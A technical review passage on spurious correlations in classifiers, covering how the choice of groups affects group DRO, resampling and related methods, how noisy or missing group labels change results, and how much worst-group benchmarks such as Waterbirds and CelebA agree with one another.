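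They based their design on a real case. A chest X-ray model was more accurate for one sex than for the other, and rebalancing the training data by sex didn't help. Researchers later found that chest drains and ECG wires appeared at different rates in men's and women's X-rays, and that the model used these objects as signs of disease. When the researchers balanced the test data for these objects, the model was equally accurate for both sexes.

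Alloula and colleagues therefore use a label $Y$, a spurious attribute $A$ (like the drain) and a further attribute $S$ (like the patient's sex). Each takes the values 0 and 1 equally often. In training, $A$ agrees with $Y$ in 95% of the examples with $S=0$ and 80% of those with $S=1$. The three attributes define eight cells, and each class contains these four:

| | $A$ agrees with $Y$ | $A$ disagrees with $Y$ |
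| --- | --- | --- |
| $S=0$ | 23.75% | 1.25% |
| $S=1$ | 20% | 5% |

In the test data, all eight cells are the same size, so $A$ says nothing about $Y$.

On data with the training proportions, a classifier that used only $A$ would be right on 95% of the examples with $S=0$ and 80% of those with $S=1$. Its accuracy would differ by 15 points between the sexes even though it doesn't use sex.

They built four datasets with these proportions:

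| Data | Label $Y$ | Spurious attribute $A$ | Other attribute $S$ | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits | Odd or even | Black or white background | Red or green digit | 60,000 |
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert) | Fluid around the lung | Pacemaker | Sex | 3,225 |
| CelebA | Blond hair | Gender | Smiling | 12,500 |
| Online comments | Toxic | Mentions gender | Mentions religion | 8,900 |

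With ordinary training, accuracy was between 88.6% and 95.4% on validation data with the same proportions as the training data, but between 65.9% and 86.5% on the balanced test data. In all four datasets, validation accuracy differed more between the two $S$ groups than between the two $A$ groups. On the X-rays, for example, the gap was 11.6 points between the $S$ groups and 5.8 points between the $A$ groups. A developer who saw only the validation results would probably group by $S$.

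### Results for each grouping

Alloula and colleagues tested four methods. Group DRO and resampling change how much each group counts in training. "Domain-independent" training gives each group its own final layer on top of a shared network, and the model predicts the class using the layer with the strongest output. CFair trains the network to give different groups similar representations.

They measured accuracy on the same two test groups, $S=0$ and $S=1$, whatever groups they used for training. The table averages the results of group DRO and resampling over the four datasets.

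| Groups used in training | Lower accuracy of the two $S$ groups | Gap between them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (ordinary training) | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| Random | 69.3% | 7.5 |
| $S$ | 69.4% | 7.2 |
| $S$ and $Y$ | 69.9% | 7.4 |
| $A$ | 69.6% | 7.4 |
| $Y$ | 69.6% | 7.7 |
| Aligned and conflicting examples | 77.2% | 4.0 |
| $A$ and $Y$ | 77.9% | 3.2 |
| $Y$, $S$ and $A$ | 79.2% | 2.0 |

Grouping by $S$ was no better for the $S$ groups than grouping at random. Grouping by $A$ and $Y$, which ignores $S$, raised the lower accuracy by 7.4 points and halved the gap. In the most extreme comparison, grouping by $A$ and $Y$ did 21 points better than a grouping based on $S$.

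The one-point loss in the table is smaller than the variation between training runs (about two points), so it doesn't prove that grouping by $S$ does harm. The AUC on the whole test set is better evidence, since it fell in 10 of the 16 combinations of dataset and method when the groups were based on $S$. (The paper reports no effect in "the remaining 4", which leaves two combinations unaccounted for.) The largest drop was 0.14, for CFair on the digits.

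The right groups depend partly on the method. Grouping by $A$ alone doesn't help group DRO or resampling, but it raised the AUC of domain-independent training by 0.07 on the X-rays. Domain-independent training uses a separate final layer for each group, so each layer is trained only on patients with a pacemaker or only on patients without one, and can't use the pacemaker to separate the classes. A final layer trained on a group from a single class couldn't learn to separate the classes at all, so Alloula and colleagues left $Y$ out of the groups for domain-independent training and CFair.

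They conclude that a disparity between groups isn't a sufficient reason to train on those groups, but they don't suggest changing the groups used for evaluation. A hospital that cares about accuracy for men and women should still measure it for each, even if the best training groups are defined by the presence of a pacemaker.

### What reweighting can change

Reweighting changes the proportions between groups but not the mix within each group. In this design, 95% of the examples with $S=0$ and 80% of those with $S=1$ are aligned. At least 80% of the weighted training data is therefore aligned under any weighting of these two groups, compared with 50% of the test data.

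To compare groupings, Alloula and colleagues calculate how close each one can bring the training proportions to the test proportions. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_j P_j \ln\frac{P_j}{Q_j}.$$

The paper writes the divergence with the training distribution as $P$ and the test distribution as $Q$, but its printed values match the opposite order. With the test distribution as $P$, each of the eight cells has $P_j = 0.125$. Each of the four training shares in the table of cells occurs in both classes, so the divergence before reweighting is

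$$\frac{2}{8}\left[\ln\frac{0.125}{0.2375} + \ln\frac{0.125}{0.0125} + \ln\frac{0.125}{0.2} + \ln\frac{0.125}{0.05}\right] = \frac{-0.642 + 2.303 - 0.470 + 0.916}{4} \approx 0.527.$$

Resampling by $S$ gives each value of $S$ half of the weight. Each already has half, so the divergence is still 0.527.

Resampling by $A$ and $Y$ gives each of the four groups a quarter of the weight. The aligned groups shrink from 43.75% each to 25%, and the conflicting groups grow from 6.25% to 25%. Within an aligned group, the cells for $S=0$ and $S=1$ become 13.57% and 11.43%. Within a conflicting group, they become 5% and 20%. The divergence is now

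$$\frac{2}{8}\left[\ln\frac{0.125}{0.1357} + \ln\frac{0.125}{0.05} + \ln\frac{0.125}{0.1143} + \ln\frac{0.125}{0.2}\right] \approx 0.113.$$

Resampling by all three attributes makes the eight cells equal, so the divergence is zero. Recomputing the values in the order that the paper's notation calls for gives smaller numbers but the same ranking:

| Groups, with equal weights | As printed (test to training) | As written (training to test) |
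| --- | --- | --- |
| None, or $S$ | 0.527 | 0.344 |
| $A$ and $Y$ | 0.113 | 0.098 |
| $Y$, $S$ and $A$ | 0 | 0 |

The order matters slightly for group DRO, which can learn unequal weights. In the written order, putting extra weight on $S=1$ would lower the divergence from 0.344 to 0.332, so grouping by $S$ would help a little. In the printed order, equal weights are best for $S$.

The remaining 0.113 comes from the uneven mix inside the groups. After resampling by $A$ and $Y$, $A$ and $Y$ agree in half of all examples, as intended, but they agree in 73% of the examples with $S=0$ and 36% of those with $S=1$. A classifier can therefore benefit from using $A$ in opposite ways for the two values of $S$. Alloula and colleagues describe this as a new correlation between $S$ and $Y$, but by their own probabilities, $S$ and $Y$ stay unrelated overall and become related only among examples with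 the same value of $A$.

A classifier's test error is known to be at most its training error plus the total variation distance between the training and test distributions, provided the correct labelling rule is the same in both. That distance is 0.375 before reweighting. A classifier that uses only $A$ has an error of 12.5% on the training distribution and 50% on the test distribution, so its test error equals the bound. Resampling by $A$ and $Y$ reduces the distance to 0.171.

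Across the groupings, the lowest reachable divergence was strongly correlated with test AUC, with coefficients between 0.73 and 0.97. This correlation mostly reflects whether a grouping uses $A$ and $Y$ together, because six of the 15 groupings have a divergence of 0.527, eight lie between 0.113 and 0.189, and one is at zero. Calculating the divergence also requires knowing which attributes matter and how common each combination will be in the test data, and Alloula and colleagues acknowledge that this information is rarely available in practice.

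### Wrong group labels

To test how accurate group labels need to be, Alloula and colleagues corrupted 1% to 50% of the labels for the groups based on $A$ and $Y$, leaving the class labels unchanged. Group DRO and resampling got worse once more than 10% of the group labels were wrong, but still outperformed ordinary training. With 50% wrong, accuracy on the worse of the two $S$ groups was 74.1%, about halfway between the accuracies with ordinary training and with correct group labels. Domain-independent training was more sensitive to wrong group labels, and often did worse than ordinary training even when few were wrong.

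The kind of mistake matters, though. According to the paper's appendix, the wrong labels follow the group proportions of the training data, as if the labels of some examples had been shuffled. If 5% of the labels are shuffled, at least 95% of the labels in every recorded group are still correct, however small the group is.

Independent annotation mistakes affect small groups much more than large ones. Suppose an annotator misreads 5% of the backgrounds in Waterbirds. About 53 of the 1,057 waterbirds on water are then recorded as being on land, while about 53 of the 56 on land are recorded correctly. About half of the images recorded as waterbirds on land are therefore in the wrong group, even though 95% of the annotations are right.

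Like impure clusters, these labels would hide failures in evaluation but still help in resampling, where the real waterbirds on land would get about 12.5% of the total weight.

### Random and finer groups

Training with random groups usually gave worse results than ordinary training. A random group has about the same mix as the whole dataset, so reweighting can't move the training data closer to the test data. Alloula and colleagues suggest that the methods are a little worse than ordinary training when both use the same distribution. They advise against using them when nobody knows whether the recorded attributes are related to the problem.

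Splitting useful groups further did no harm. Randomly dividing each of the four groups based on $A$ and $Y$ in two gave a lower $S$ accuracy of 77.8%, compared with 77.9% before. This is expected, because a random half of a group has the same mix as the whole group. Meaningful splits of the online comments, such as separating mentions of men from other mentions of gender, also made no significant difference.

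They infer that finer groups are unlikely to hurt and may help someone who isn't sure which attribute is responsible. That seems reasonable for eight groups, but very small groups can hurt. In the digit task with few eights, Sohoni and colleagues found that training on 100 clusters per class gave lower worst-digit accuracy than ordinary training.

Alloula and colleagues repeated the digit experiments with a weaker correlation (77.5% aligned instead of 87.5%) and with only 7,000 images, and found the same patterns. All of their experiments involve a spurious correlation, so they don't show which groups to use when a subclass is hard to classify or has unreliable labels.

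### Group labels in the validation set

Many methods that train without group labels still need them in a validation set to choose settings, such as how long *Just Train Twice* trains its first network. Those labels therefore determine which network the researchers report.

Last-layer retraining uses the validation set's group labels more directly, by retraining the network's final layer on a group-balanced sample of that set. Comparisons often list it as needing no group labels in training, although it trains the final layer on these labelled validation images.

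*SAGE* lists the worst-group accuracy of two methods on CelebA, with and without group labels for validation. *Just Train Twice* reached 81.1% with the labels and 40.6% without them. Learning from Failure, the method of Nam and colleagues, reached 77.2% with them and 24.4% without. Ordinary training reached 44.6% in the same table, so both methods did worse than ordinary training when tuned without group labels. The exact sizes of these drops are uncertain. The figures without labels come from a 2022 paper, and the table gives each method exactly the same average accuracy in both settings, which is unlikely for networks chosen in different ways.

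The results also depend on which groups the validation labels describe. Alloula and colleagues trained several versions of *Just Train Twice* and used different groups to choose between them. The table gives the test AUC.

| How they chose the network | Digits | X-rays | CelebA | Comments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training, for comparison | 0.792 | 0.740 | 0.943 | 0.805 |
| Overall accuracy, no groups | 0.925 | 0.734 | 0.948 | 0.786 |
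| Groups based on $S$ | 0.890 | 0.791 | 0.948 | 0.786 |
| Groups based on $A$ and $Y$ | 0.925 | 0.791 | 0.943 | 0.831 |
| Groups based on $Y$, $S$ and $A$ | 0.922 | 0.682 | 0.943 | 0.831 |

Choosing by $A$ and $Y$ matched or beat ordinary training on every dataset, while choosing by overall accuracy did slightly worse than ordinary training on the X-rays and comments. Grouping by all three attributes had worked best for reweighting, but choosing by those groups gave the worst network for the X-rays. This is probably because the X-ray dataset is small and the rarest cells make up 1.25% of it, so their validation accuracies are very noisy. Many values in the table are identical, presumably because different criteria picked the same network, so the table has fewer independent comparisons than entries.

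A validation set can provide information about groups even if it has no group labels. On the balanced Waterbirds validation set, a classifier that uses only the background has an accuracy of 50%, so even average accuracy would reveal its reliance on the background. But most users' validation data will have the same correlation as their training data.

*SAGE* is meant to replace the labelled validation set with generated images. It fine-tunes an image generator on the clusters it found, generates the same number of images for each group of similar clusters, and retrains the last layer on them. Retraining on these images accounts for most of the improvement. Adding generated images to the training set raised worst-group accuracy only from 73.2% to 77.5% on Waterbirds and from 44.6% to 49.8% on CelebA. The complete method reached 89.5% on Waterbirds and 85.7% on CelebA.

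The size of the generated set also affects worst-group accuracy. When *SAGE* retrained the last layer of an ordinary network on generated sets of three sizes, worst-group accuracy on the cats and dogs of MetaShift was 62.6%, 68.5% and 73.4%. Without group labels, a user has no direct way to tell which size is best. On CelebA, the best generated set gave 82.6% and a real balanced set gave 62.8%, but this comparison puts the real images at a disadvantage because *SAGE* left out two steps of the usual procedure, averaging over several balanced samples and adding a penalty on the weights. Elsewhere, *SAGE* lists 88.3% for the usual procedure.

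### When the validation set has two minority images

Delzer and Bender tested correction methods in conditions closer to those of a small medical study. Most of their datasets have 1,000 images, with 800 for training and 200 for validation. In the main design, 98% of each class has the usual value of the spurious attribute, so each minority group has eight training images and two validation images.

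If a group has two images, its measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Suppose one classifier is 90% accurate on the group and another is 60% accurate, and their errors are independent. The better classifier fails to score higher 45% of the time, usually because the two tie. Delzer and Bender conclude that the shortage of minority images makes choosing models and settings unreliable.

Each method that needs group labels was run twice, once with the true labels and once with labels from SpRAy, which clusters explanation heatmaps much as *ExMap* does. SpRAy worked poorly when features were complex or imbalance was severe. Gender in CelebA was difficult because it depends on many small cues, such as make-up, hairstyle and chin shape, and the heatmaps don't form clear clusters.

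Methods based on explanations of the network's decisions generally did better than group DRO and last-layer retraining. The most consistent was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which works as follows:

1. For each image, generate a slightly altered version that changes the network's prediction.
2. Ask a teacher whether the altered image really belongs to the new class.
3. If it doesn't, add it to the training set with its original label, and train the network again.

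If the network relies on a watermark to detect smiles, for example, the generator might make the watermark bolder and leave the mouth unchanged. The teacher rejects the change, and the new image joins the rare group of unsmiling faces with bold watermarks. The method can therefore fill a group that was empty in the training data, which reweighting can't do.

The method doesn't use group labels, but the teacher supplies similar information. In practice the teacher would be an expert, though an unbiased model can replace the expert in large experiments. Both supply information about what the label is supposed to mean, which images and labels alone can't provide. The method's advantage over group DRO may therefore come partly from better supervision.

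### Worst-group scores in 2026

Two papers from 2026, *SAGE* and one by Garg and colleagues, sort methods by the group labels they use. The table combines the worst-group accuracies they report and includes four methods not described earlier. MaskTune hides the parts of an image that a trained network relies on most and continues training on the masked images. DISC looks for concepts with an unstable relationship to the label and changes the training data to weaken them. DaC takes images apart and recombines the pieces. Correct-N-Contrast trains a network to give similar representations to images of the same class that an earlier network classified differently.

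| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds, *SAGE* | Waterbirds, Garg and colleagues | CelebA, *SAGE* | CelebA, Garg and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | none | 73.2% | 63.3% | 44.6% | 40.3% |
| MaskTune | none | 86.4% | | 78.0% | |
| DISC | none | 88.7% | | | |
| *SAGE* | none | 89.5% | | 85.7% | |
| Neural classification trees | none | | 88.0% | | 86.1% |
| *ExMap* | none | | 92.5% | | 84.4% |
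| *Just Train Twice* | validation | 86.7% | 86.7% | 81.1% | 81.1% |
| EIIL | validation | | 87.3% | | 81.3% |
| Correct-N-Contrast | validation | 88.5% | 88.5% | 88.8% | 88.8% |
| DaC | validation | 92.3% | | 81.9% | |
| Last-layer retraining | validation | 92.9% | 92.1% | 88.3% | 86.9% |
| Group DRO | training and validation | 89.9% | 90.7% | 88.9% | 89.3% |

On these figures, group labels now make little difference on Waterbirds. *ExMap* scores higher than group DRO and is within half a point of DaC and last-layer retraining, the best methods that use labels. On CelebA, the best method without labels is about three points behind group DRO.

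*SAGE* claims the best worst-group accuracy of any method without group labels, but its comparison leaves out *ExMap* and the neural classification trees. *ExMap* is three points ahead of *SAGE* on Waterbirds, and the trees are 0.4 points ahead on CelebA. The CelebA difference means nothing in practice, because the test set has 180 blond men and one photograph changes the accuracy for that group by more than half a point.

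Both papers copied many of these figures from earlier work that used different networks and settings. Their scores for ordinary training on Waterbirds differ by ten points. Garg and colleagues list 87.3% for EIIL on Waterbirds, whereas Creager and colleagues, who introduced EIIL, reported 78.7%.

A method's rank also depends heavily on the dataset. *Just Train Twice* does far better than ordinary training on both datasets in the table. Garg and colleagues adapted it to two tasks where a misleading background isn't the main problem for the worst subclass. On the digits with few eights, its worst-digit accuracy was 92.2%, compared with 93.9% for ordinary training. On skin lesions that had needed a biopsy, its AUC was 0.827, compared with 0.875 for ordinary training. Giving extra weight to errors seems to have hurt performance in both tasks.

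### Whether benchmarks agree

Bell and colleagues examined this disagreement using published results for 22 methods. If two benchmarks measured the same ability, methods that did well on one should do well on the other. But worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was only mildly correlated with worst-group accuracy on CelebA, and it was negatively correlated with worst-group accuracy on NICO++. Last-layer retraining was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++.

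They propose three requirements for a valid benchmark of spurious correlations:

- **Ordinary training fails.** Its accuracy must differ between groups, or there is no worst group to improve.
- **The benchmark separates methods.** Different methods must get different worst-group accuracies.
- **It agrees with similar benchmarks.** Two benchmarks on which the spurious correlation causes about the same difficulty should rank methods in about the same way.

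The last requirement needs a measure of similarity, and Bell and colleagues use $K$, the statistic that compares a reweighted model with an ordinary one on the worst group. A simpler measure, the mutual information between the attribute and the label, would reflect only how often they occur together. $K$ also depends on how easily the network can learn the attribute and how hard the intended task is. For example, a network given only grey images can't use a correlation with colour, however strong.

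For each benchmark, they then measure how quickly its agreement with other benchmarks falls as the difference in $K$ grows. A value of 0.41 means the correlation between two benchmarks' method scores falls by about 0.41 for each unit of difference in $K$. A value near zero means benchmarks with similar $K$ agree no more than those with dissimilar $K$.

| Benchmark | $K$ | Spread between groups, ordinary training | Spread between methods | Fall in agreement per unit of $K$ |
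| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |
| Animals and plants | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
| Coloured digits | 0.80 | 35.68 | 22.45 | 0.24 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.40 | 8.06 | 0.30 |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |

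The spreads are standard deviations in percentage points. ImageNetBG, a set of photographs for studying the role of backgrounds, fails all three requirements. MultiNLI and the animals and plants dataset fail only the last. The latter dataset has no usable shortcut, so its failure suggests that the test works.

The line between passing and failing is less clear than the verdicts suggest, since a spread between methods of 2.16 points counts as a failure and one of 2.95 as a pass. The verdict on MultiNLI is also weaker than it looks, because the test compares MultiNLI with all the other benchmarks, most of which consist of images. $K$ depends on the network, and Bell and colleagues say that values from an image network and a language network aren't comparable. They also make a broader point that doesn't depend on this test, which is that MultiNLI's creators designed it to measure language understanding,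 and other researchers later adopted it as a test of spurious correlations.

NICO++ has a $K$ of −0.47, so reweighting made its worst group slightly worse. This fits the earlier observation that some of its groups have no training images. A method that does well on Waterbirds by removing a shortcut will not necessarily do well on combinations the network has never seen.

Calculating $K$ requires group labels, both to train the reweighted model and to identify the worst test group. $K$ became less informative when Bell and colleagues added errors to the attribute labels. The choice of attribute affects $K$ just as much. If someone calculated $K$ for the data of Alloula and colleagues with groups based on $S$, the groups would be the same size and every example would get the same weight, so the reweighted model would be an ordinary model and $K$ would be about zero. The benchmark would seem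 to have no problem with spurious correlations, even though $A$ agrees with the label in 87.5% of the training examples.

Bell and colleagues suggest that practitioners calculate $K$ for a new dataset, find the benchmark with the closest $K$, and use the method that did best there. They tested this on eight datasets by treating each in turn as new. The suggested method was the best choice, or tied for best, on five. The alternatives were group DRO, which had the best average over all benchmarks, and resampling, which had the best average over the valid ones.

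The average gains over the eight datasets were small. The closest-benchmark rule beat group DRO by about 0.3 points of worst-group accuracy, while always using resampling beat it by about 0.8. Much of the difference comes from MetaShift, where the rule picked a method that scored 72.3% and resampling scored 80.0%. Anyone with enough group labels to calculate $K$ could also try several methods on the new dataset and compare their worst-group accuracies.

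Bell and colleagues also object to CelebA's gender labels, which are binary and assigned by outside annotators. They consider this harmful to people who don't fit those categories. They recommend that researchers stop using CelebA as a benchmark, although it is one of the valid benchmarks by their own measurements.
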